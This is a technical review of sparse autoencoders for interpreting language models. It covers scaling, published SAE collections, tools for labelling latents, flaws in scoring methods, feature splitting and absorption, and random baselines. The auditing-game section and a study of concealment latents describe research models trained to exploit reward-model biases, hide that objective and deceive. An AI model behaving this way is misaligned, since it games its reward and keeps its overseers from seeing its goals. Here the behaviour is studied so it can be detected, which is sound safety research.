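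It was unclear whether the method would work on large models. Bricken and colleagues had warned that training an SAE might cost more than training the language model itself. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One latent, for the Golden Gate Bridge, later became famous through a steering demonstration. A month later, OpenAI reported training an SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens.

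| Language model | Latents | Dead | Live latents, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

OpenAI's dictionary therefore had more live latents than Anthropic's largest, though it was half the size. Anthropic's three SAEs used fewer than 300 latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance. To decide how to allocate compute, Templeton and colleagues first trained many smaller SAEs and measured how the loss depended on width and training time. As compute increased, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

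The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are of limited use to outsiders, who cannot access either model's activations. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) provided SAEs with about 16,000 to a million latents for Gemma 2, whose weights are public. Researchers without the budget to train an SAE could download one.

Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has at least twelve SAEs, one for each combination of three locations (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), two widths (about 16,000 and 256,000) and two values of L0 (10 and 100). Four depths in each model have SAEs with more widths and L0 values, including residual-stream SAEs with a million latents. The collection also contains transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input.

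The new SAEs combine several of the fixes described above. They use JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, and initialize each encoder row to point in the same direction as its latent's decoder vector. Their sparsity penalty grows with the squared distance between the number of active latents and a chosen target, so the researchers can target an L0 of 100 without trial and error. A second penalty applies to latents that are active too often. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues continued training the same SAEs on conversations in which Gemma wrote the replies.

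Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page still presented Gemma Scope 2 as its current collection in July 2026. However, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* said that the team had already given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority by the time of the release.

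## Finding and labelling a feature with a trained SAE

A downloaded SAE is a set of weights, and its latents are numbered but not labelled. A short computation is enough to find a latent that seems relevant to a text or concept, but working out what that latent responds to takes longer and is easier to get wrong.

### Loading an SAE beside its model

SAELens, an open-source Python library, downloads published SAEs and applies them to activations. An SAE only works on activations from the model, layer and location that supplied its training data, so the user has to load that model too. The main example in SAELens' *Usage Guide* is a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

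1. Load the model and the SAE.
2. Run a text through the model, such as "The capital of France is", and save the residual stream at layer 12, which has 2,304 numbers per token.
3. Pass these numbers through the SAE's encoder to get about 16,000 values per token, nearly all of them zero.
4. List the ten latents with the highest values at the last token.

TransformerLens, a popular library for running models in interpretability research, modifies a model's activations by default, but most SAEs were trained on unmodified ones. This mismatch produces no error message. The guide recommends a loading function that leaves the activations unmodified. A quick check is to compute L0 and the reconstruction error on ordinary text and compare them with the published figures. The guide excludes the first token from its L0 because that token only marks the start of the text and its activations are unlike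 those of other tokens.

SAELens can also add the reconstruction error back, so that the model runs on its original activations while the SAE is attached. Switching off a latent then removes only that latent's contribution.

### A latent's page on Neuronpedia

Most people find out what a numbered latent responds to by looking it up on Neuronpedia (2023), a free website created by Johnny Lin. By March 2025 it covered 11 models, with over 60 million latents and similar units and over 50 million descriptions, according to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025). Its page layout is based on dashboards that Anthropic released for its own SAEs and that Callum McDougall reproduced as open-source software (*Announcing Neuronpedia*).

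A page mainly lists the latent's strongest examples, the passages in which it reached its highest values, with shading to show how active it was on each token. The page also gives the latent's density, the share of tokens on which it is active. For one latent, Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens in total. The latent's density was 0.003%, so it was active on roughly 94 of them.

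A histogram shows how often the latent takes each value when it is active. The strongest examples come from the far right of this histogram. For many latents, most activations are on the left, where values are low and the text may look quite different from the strongest examples.

Another list shows which output tokens the latent raises or lowers most. Each token's value is the dot product of the latent's decoder direction with the vector the model uses to score that token. For the latent above, the ten most raised tokens are all variants of "dashboard" and "dash", with increases of 1.12 to 2.17, and no token falls by more than 0.36. The list is less helpful for a latent that Neuronpedia describes as "references to data visualization techniques, particularly bar and pie charts". Its top tokens are "bars", "bar" and the word fragment "okit", all at 0.07. The calculation covers only the latent's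 direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers.

Most pages also have a description written by a language model, sometimes with a score. Users can type in their own text and see where the latent is active, as Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains. This is the easiest way to test a guess about what the latent responds to.

### From text to latents

One way to use an SAE is to start from a text of interest, such as an answer in which the model behaved oddly, and inspect the latents active on it. With an L0 near 100, a ten-token sentence has about 1,000 activations to look through. The latents with the highest values are often active on a great deal of other text too, so comparing each latent's value with its density helps to find those that are active here but rarely elsewhere.

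This route needs no labelled data and can reveal features the user did not expect. Its weakness is that the user chooses which latents to take seriously, and for almost any theory about the text, one or two of the hundreds of latents will probably have descriptions that fit. Switching a latent off and checking whether the output changes tests the theory better than reading the latent's description.

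### From a concept to latents

The other way is to start from a concept and collect texts with and without it. Each latent then gets a score:

score of latent i = average of fᵢ over texts with the concept − average of fᵢ over texts without it

This is the difference of means from linear probes, computed on the SAE's code instead of the activations. The same advice about examples applies, including the use of minimal pairs and held-out data. The ranking depends on scale. A latent whose mean rises from 40 to 42 scores 2 and outranks one whose mean rises from 0 to 1.5, although the second may be a much better detector. Dividing each difference by the latent's standard deviation, or comparing the share of texts in each set that activate the latent, avoids this problem.

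With 16,384 latents, about 164 will pass a 1% significance test by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so an overall threshold of 5% becomes about 0.0003% per latent. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* applied this correction to a model trained to deceive, comparing responses in which it concealed something with responses in which it confessed. Forty-three latents passed. The difference disappeared when activations were averaged over whole conversations instead of only the model's responses. A comparison with the base model showed that some of the latents reflected linguistic patterns that predated the deceptive training. A latent found this way may therefore respond to how concealment is worded.

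Searching the descriptions for the concept is quicker, but it only finds latents whose descriptions are accurate, and it requires knowing what to search for. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, tried to make browsing easier by arranging the descriptions of 36,864 latents on a map, with similar ones close together, so that users can zoom in from broad groups to single latents.

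### Automated interpretation

Millions of latents are too many to describe by hand, so automated interpretation uses a language model to write the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) published an open-source system for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed, and it generated a short description. They estimated the cost at $200 per million latents.

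The choice of text determines which latents get a description. In an SAE with 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents were never active on the web text, compared with 1% on a dataset closer to the SAE's training data.

The choice of examples determines how broad the description is. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples often produced concise, specific descriptions that did not fit the latent's weaker activity. Sampling evenly across all strengths could produce descriptions too vague to be useful. Descriptions based on a random sample covered more varied uses of the latent but sometimes fit the strongest examples less well.

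Some errors come from the prompt. Marcílio-Jr and Eler marked active tokens with double angle brackets, and several of the resulting descriptions mention the brackets as if they were part of what the latent detects. One description on Neuronpedia consists of the labelling model's working notes. It contains a list of the latent's strongest tokens, including "Lookout", "alan" and four copies of "locked", followed by a proposal to look for commonalities.

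### Scoring a description

To check a description, a second language model uses it to predict something about the latent. Paulo and colleagues compared several versions of this test, including:

| Method | Task for the scoring model |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the latent's value at every token; the score is the correlation with the real values |
| Detection | Decide whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage |
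| Fuzzing | Decide whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones on which the latent is active |
| Intervention | Judge how well the description fits text that the model wrote while the researchers changed the latent |

A description can score well on fuzzing but badly on detection if it names the right word but not the contexts where that word matters. Intervention scoring exists because a description of when a latent is active may not predict the latent's effect on the output.

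A description's score should be compared with a baseline. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues tested each description on 14 passages: ten random ones, two where the latent activated most strongly, and two others sampled in proportion to activation strength. Most latents are so rare that they will nearly always be inactive on the random passages. A scoring model that answered "inactive" every time would then be right on 10 of 14, or 71%. A description that fitted only the two strongest passages could reach 86%.

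Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more serious problem in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. Passages where the latent was inactive had an average of 3.6 highlighted tokens, compared with 1.9 where it was active. Chen wrote a rule that used only the number of highlights in a passage and information about how many the inactive passages had. It achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages) of 0.969, while the language models given the descriptions reached 0.838.

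The language models did not seem to use this shortcut, and Chen did not show that published rankings of latents were wrong. The descriptions were also informative. On ordinary passages without the shortcut, one scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the latents' real values when it saw the right descriptions, and 0.013 when it saw shuffled ones. But a score of 0.84 means little unless we know what a rule that ignores the description would score. SAEs trained on random models can also score nearly as well as those trained on real models.

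*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) leaves out the description. In one of its tests, the judge sees several passages that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. This measures whether the activating passages have something recognisable in common, without penalising the latent for a badly written description.

### Precision and recall

Even a convincing description may cover far more text than the latent responds to. Suppose a latent's label is "requests for medical advice", and someone checks it against 10,000 texts, of which 200 are such requests:

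| | Medical requests | Other texts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Latent inactive | 152 | 9,798 | 9,950 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the label, here 48 of 50, or 96%. Recall is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the latent, here 48 of 200, or 24%. A detector based on this latent would miss about three quarters of medical requests.

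The latent's page would not show this, because every example on it comes from the top row of the table. If the 20 strongest examples are all medical requests, the label looks perfect. Automated scoring would probably not show it either, because ten random texts have only about a 14% chance of including any of the 152 missed requests. Measuring recall requires a set of medical requests collected without using the latent.

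Low recall can mean that the label is too broad. For example, the latent may respond only to questions about doses, and detect nearly all of those. Low recall can also mean that the latent is unreliable even on texts very similar to those that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this unreliability without using labels. They gave 15 passages that activated a latent to GPT-4.1-mini, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the share of these that activated the latent, which they called the latent's sensitivity.

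They applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new passages were good enough, people rated 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent. The raters judged 79% of these to be indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

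Most of the interpretable latents therefore passed, but the test was lenient. Tian and colleagues had excluded 79% of the latents they sampled because they activated too rarely or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. The new passages also imitated examples chosen mostly because they activated the latent strongly, so a latent could score 100% and still miss most of what its label describes. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, which is another drawback of large dictionaries.

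### Reading a latent's role from the weights

All these descriptions depend on which texts researchers run through the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead inferred what latents do from the weights of the SAE and the language model. They multiplied each latent's encoder row by the model's token embeddings to find which input tokens would activate it. They multiplied its decoder direction by the output matrix, as Neuronpedia does, to find which tokens it promotes. They also multiplied the decoder direction by the weights of the next layer's attention heads, to see whether the latent changes which earlier tokens the current token attends to, or how much later tokens attend to the current token.

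Liu and Deng counted a latent as "semantic" if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in meaning, and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. When they judged latents by output tokens, an average of 24% passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set so that half of the latents in one chosen layer would pass each test. A latent for sarcasm or contradiction would fail, because no group of similar tokens expresses either.

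The pattern across layers is more robust, since it changed little with other thresholds. In Llama-3.1-8B, many latents in early layers matched particular input tokens, but almost none promoted particular output tokens. By the last layer, more than half of the latents promoted a coherent group of output tokens. In Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, that share was high in early and late layers and lower in between.

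Liu and Deng checked these predictions by switching latents off. Switching off a "semantic" latent changed the score of its top output token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents of matched size. Switching off latents that the weights linked to attention also changed attention far more than switching off comparison latents. Some latents may therefore matter mainly for moving information between tokens, which a description of the texts that activate them would miss.

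### The auditing game

In the cases so far, the user had a particular text or concept to investigate. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a harder test, in which researchers had to find out what was wrong with a model without knowing what to look for.

One team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings and scores the chatbot's answers. The team invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude on documents describing these biases as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The team also trained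 it never to reveal this objective.

Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After a period of open exploration, Anthropic told them about one of the 52 behaviours. To win, a team had to explain what caused that behaviour and list the other behaviours with the same cause. One team had no access to the training data.

The teams tried many approaches, including chatting with the model, cataloguing its quirks and having it rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the start of its answers as if it were thinking in private, and its continuations sometimes showed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models.

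Three teams won, and the team without the training data did not. The winners made their breakthrough when they found the small set of training documents that described the biases. They could then read the list of biases or get it from the model by asking the right questions.

The fastest win took one researcher 90 minutes with an SAE. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active latents. One latent activated most strongly on training documents about reward model biases. The SAE thus let the researcher search the training data by starting from a prompt and finding documents that activated the same latent.

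Semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar their meaning is to a query, found the documents as effectively as the SAE when given the same prompt, without using the audited model's activations. Anthropic tried this simpler method because the prompt and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly. The result cast doubt on the initial impression that the SAE had extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

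The SAE did better than semantic search when the starting point was the behaviour itself. Suppose an auditor notices that the model has put chocolate in an omelette. Semantic search only finds more recipes, because it looks for training documents that resemble the query. But while the model was writing the recipe, latents for reward model biases were active alongside those for cooking, and switching the bias latents on and off showed that they contributed to the chocolate appearing. The SAE thus linked the recipe to documents on an entirely different subject.

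It is unclear how far this result would apply to a real audit. A real model's problem may not trace back to a small set of documents that explain it, and Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the SAE was trained on the documents about the biases.

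Sheshadri and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a similar hidden objective and examined it with a public SAE that had not been trained on those documents. They added up each latent's activity at the start of the model's replies and looked at the 20 with the highest totals. One of these was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending films, adding needless decimal places or encouraging people to vote. It was also active on the documents about the biases.

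But in the original Llama model, the same latent responded mainly to chemistry terms and other technical text, along with some text about machine learning. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, so they could not tell whether an auditor who found this latent would have uncovered the objective.

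## Whether SAE latents are the model's own features

A latent can have an accurate description without matching any feature that the language model represents. A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents while splitting, merging or mixing the model's features. Very different dictionaries can also do about equally well, so which one training produces depends partly on chance. Researchers have therefore started to compare SAEs with random baselines, and the baselines score almost as well on several common measures.

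### Splitting

In feature splitting, several specific latents in a large SAE replace one general latent in a smaller one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explain this with a model that represents "pet", "dog" and "cat" along three separate directions, where "pet" is active whenever either of the others is. What the SAE learns depends on how many latents it has for this family:

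- With one latent, the direction is mostly "pet", and the latent is active on every text about a pet.
- With two, one points along "pet" plus "dog" and the other along "pet" plus "cat". Each text needs only one active latent, and no latent is active on all pets.
- With three, each feature can have its own latent, so the general one comes back.

The last arrangement needs two active latents per text, so training may not produce it if L0 is too low. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, a general latent for the letter "a" faded at medium widths and returned at the largest. When they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the latent no longer faded, which suggests that a low L0 was the main cause.

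Splitting could also explain why large dictionaries contain clusters of similar latents. Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was near latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco. Peng and colleagues suggest that the directions of all these latents share a component for the area.

One can look for smaller components within an SAE's latents by training a second SAE on its decoder directions. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* used this method to break a latent for Einstein into "science", "famous", "German", "astronomy", "energy" and "starts with E". This shows that a latent with one clear meaning need not be a basic unit, though it doesn't prove that the language model builds Einstein out of these parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of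 Analysis*, reject the idea that SAEs provide basic units.

### Absorption

In feature absorption, the general latent remains in the dictionary but doesn't activate on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "snake" along (0, 1), so the activation at the word "snake" is (1, 1). One possible dictionary has a latent for each feature. Another keeps the S latent but gives the snake latent the direction (0.71, 0.71), which already includes "starts with S", so the S latent doesn't activate on "snake".

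| Word | Activation | Active latents, separate directions | Active latents, merged direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | (1, 0) | S at 1 | S at 1 |
| snake | (1, 1) | S at 1, snake at 1 | snake at 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, but merging lowers the L1 penalty on "snake" from 2 to 1.41 and a penalty on the number of active latents from 2 to 1. TopK has no penalty, but merging frees one of its k latents to reduce the error elsewhere. The S latent has to stay off on "snake", which its encoder can achieve by projecting the activation onto (1, −1).

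The S latent then has perfect precision but incomplete recall, because it misses "snake" and any other word whose own latent has absorbed the letter. The S latent's description would not help a user guess which words it misses.

Peng and colleagues' SAEs for one of Google's text models show the pattern clearly. For the most general "a" latent at each width, they measured the share of inputs with each prefix that activated it:

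| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general "a" latent in most of those cases, and each of their directions contained a good part of the general "a" direction. "Ah" had no latent of its own, so the general latent still covered it.

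Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to reduce absorption by replacing 30% of the tokens in the training text with "...", which breaks up words that usually occur together. They used Matryoshka SAEs, which already resist absorption, and a score on which 100 means no absorption. At an L0 of 20, masking raised the score from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. Raising L0 to 160 without masking helped more, giving 97.4 and 99.2. This fits the explanation above, since an SAE that can use more latents per token gains less by merging them. Masking also can't separate "snake" from its first letter, because the two always occur together.

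### Hedging

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists hedging and absorption among the ways SAEs corrupt features. David Chanin and colleagues described hedging in 2025 as a problem that arises when an SAE is narrow and features are correlated. Absorption puts part of a general feature into a specific latent, whereas hedging can put part of a specific feature into a general latent when the specific feature has no latent of its own.

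Suppose "pet" lies along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1), half of all texts about pets are about dogs, and the SAE has only one latent for both features. On pet texts, the activations are then (1, 0) half the time and (1, 1) the other half. A latent pointing along (1, 0) leaves an average squared error of 0.5. The best direction is about (0.85, 0.53), which leaves 0.19. This latent is active on every pet text, as a pet latent should be, but its direction is 32 degrees away from "pet", towards "dog". Steering with it would therefore add some of the "dog" feature too.

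A narrow SAE can also mix concepts that share little more than a word. Peng and colleagues found a latent in a 4,096-latent SAE that activated on the word "transform", on mathematical transformations, on electrical transformers, and on a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons. In the 131,072-latent SAE, these inputs mostly activated separate latents.

### Different latents from different seeds

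Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random starting weights (seeds) learn different latents. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that only about 30% of the latents in one SAE for Llama-3-8B had a match in another, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026). Researchers commonly count two latents as a match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, meaning an angle of at most about 45 degrees. This standard is loose, but random directions would almost never meet it, since two of them in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016.

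Unlike the loss for a linear probe, the loss for an SAE has many local minima of similar depth, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. If the model has more features than the SAE has latents, which of the rarer features get a latent may also depend on chance. Some of the differences between runs are only in how the latents divide up the same information. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual latents often don't recur across runs, although the subspaces they span largely do.

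A single SAE latent is weak evidence about the model's own features. If an argument depends on a latent existing for some concept, it should still hold when the SAE is retrained with a different random seed.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE also misses part of every activation. Bushnaq (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, 2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at one layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a computation through several layers needs several SAEs, and their errors may add up. Neel Nanda replied that converting a loss into compute is difficult because it depends on finding the right scaling curve.

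The missing part has structure, so it matters more than random noise would. In separate work from 2025, which Delisle and Tan summarise, Engels and colleagues showed that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of this error. An important feature of the model could therefore lie in the error, where no latent would represent it.

### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan traced part of both the seed problem and the error problem to massive activations. These are enormous values that early MLPs write into a few entries of the residual stream at a few tokens. They attract attention from other tokens and can be mostly independent of what the text is about. Because they are so large, the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models studied.

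An SAE can reconstruct one large component in many ways. For example, a single latent pointing along (1, 0) can supply the component (60, 0) at strength 60. Two latents pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also supply it, at strength 50 each, because their second entries cancel. TopK doesn't favor the single latent when enough active latents are available, so different seeds produce different sets of latents. An L1 penalty does favor it, because its strength of 60 is less than the pair's total of 100.

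The pair also looks more important than it is. Switching off one of the two leaves (30, −40), which is half the original component plus a large error in a direction where the original was zero. Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's loss rises when they switch each one off, and latents like these rank near the top. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in an SAE trained with another seed. Of 50 latents chosen at random, about 27 would have had no match.

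A single dominant direction can also inflate explained variance. If one direction holds 99% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, an explained variance of 99.8% means that the SAE misses a fifth of the remaining variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

Their remedy is to remove the main direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred, up from 4–39.5%. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 similarly raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Even with the main direction removed, only 44–68% of all latents in a dictionary recurred, so massive activations explain the instability of the most important latents much better than that of the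 rest.

The SAEs in this study were small, with four times as many latents as dimensions. Many published SAEs also avoid the worst of the problem by rescaling activations. In Gemma Scope 2, the share of variance left unexplained outside the main direction was still about 2.1 times the share left unexplained overall. Leaving out the first token solved most of the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, where the main direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3%, but not in Qwen2.5-7B, where it stayed at 99.7%.

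### SAEs on random transformers

If SAE latents show what a model has learned, then an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should look much worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

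| Version | What remains of the training |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| Randomised | Only the mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | The same, plus the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output |
| Step 0 | Nothing; these are the weights from before training |
| Control | All the weights, but every token gets fresh random noise as its starting vector |

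The control breaks the link between words and activations by giving a word such as "cat" a different vector each time it occurs. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE and completed the fuzzing test for them.

In Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC curves of the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed close to chance. The two versions also had broadly similar explained variance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

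Heap and colleagues found that the latents themselves differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the randomised models it stayed low, and many latents were active on only one or a few words. A random transformer still gives each word its own vector, and an SAE can find these vectors. A latent for the word "snake" is easy to describe and predict, so it scores well even though the model encodes nothing about what a snake is.

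The result therefore mostly shows a weakness in the score, which measures whether a latent follows a pattern that people can describe. Text contains plenty of such patterns before any model processes it, so a high average score can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. Other tests do distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should test every interpretability finding against an explicit alternative, as the comparison with random models does.

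### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its width and sparsity matched the data. They used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8 to judge whether a latent matched a true feature.

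In one version of the test, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

In the more realistic version, the most common feature was active on about 6% of activations and the rarest on about one in 316,000. Each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, and nearly all of those were among the most common features.

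These percentages count every feature equally. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that recovered 8% of the features might therefore describe around half of the feature occurrences in a typical activation. But it would be almost useless for finding rare features, which safety researchers often want to do.

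The artificial activations are also crowded, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions. A real model with about 100 features active in 4,096 dimensions would have much less interference. But TopK's 99.9% shows that the task was solvable when features were equally common, so crowding alone can't explain why the other designs did worse. Korznikov and colleagues add that real features are correlated, which should make them harder to recover than the independent features in this test.

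### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues also built SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3-8B that could learn only part of what an ordinary SAE learns. One kind had decoder directions fixed at random values. Another had a fixed random encoder, so training could change only the activation thresholds and the decoder. A "soft-frozen" kind could adjust its decoder directions, but had to keep each one within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting value. Most of the closest matches to ordinary SAEs came from the soft-frozen kind:

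| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A direction can change substantially while keeping a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction. It can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target at right angles to that starting direction, whereas an untrained random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE had therefore learned a good deal, and its encoder, which determines when each latent is active, had no such constraint.

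SAEs with a fully frozen decoder or encoder did worse, so learning clearly helps with these measures. With a random decoder, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the causal editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a random encoder, explained variance was 0.60 and the causal editing score was 0.63. Only about 30% of the latents from the random encoder had an interpretability score above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

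Sparse probing is the exception. At an L0 of 225, an SAE with a random decoder scored 0.70, the same as an ordinary SAE, and one with a random encoder scored 0.65. The test picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and among that many, some will track the concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. A new SAE design that beat these baselines by a wide margin would have better evidence behind it than most SAEs have now.

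### The theory of atomic features

The strongest recent argument for SAEs comes from Peng and colleagues. Starting from the linear representation hypothesis, they assume that every activation is exactly a sum of a few "atomic" features, and that these features occur in enough different combinations. They prove that any other dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least as many active latents as there are active atomic features. If it has fewer latents in total than there are atomic features, it must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

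They illustrate their intuition with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree standing alone, that person would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", when the single word "tree" would do. Varied experience therefore favours separate words for separate things.

A further theorem covers SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. It guarantees that a well-trained SAE with n latents recovers every feature that is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all features outside the n most common. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only with the square root of n, though simulated SAEs recovered many more. The theorem fits Korznikov and colleagues' results, where SAEs found the common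 features and missed the rare ones.

The theory predicts that common features will reappear in larger SAEs and in SAEs trained on other data. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They counted two latents as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

| Prediction | Result |
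|---|---|
| Latents in small SAEs recur in all larger ones | 73% and 69% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents matched one in each of the five larger SAEs |
| SAEs trained on different texts share latents | 26% to 59% matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components |
| Large SAEs recover general and specific features together | For word prefixes, places and species, average recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes |

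About 11,000 latents in the largest SAE for one embedding model (about 8% of the dictionary) had a counterpart in the other model's SAE, meaning a latent that was active on the same texts.

These results weaken part of the case against SAEs. Peng and colleagues' SAEs came from separate training runs, so a match rate near 70% is much better than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found. Common features were more likely to recur, which suggests that unstable latents are concentrated among the rare ones. A wider SAE with a higher L0 also seems able to fix splitting and absorption.

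These stability results don't resolve the problem raised by tests against random models. Peng and colleagues compared their SAEs with principal components, which depend heavily on the dataset, but not with SAEs for a randomised model or with frozen SAEs. An SAE for a random transformer might pass the same stability tests, because the vectors for individual words would be present in every run. Peng and colleagues suggest trying residual streams next. An embedding summarises a whole text, while the residual stream at one token also carries information for predicting the next token and, in many models, massive activations. It is an open question whether SAEs would be as stable there.

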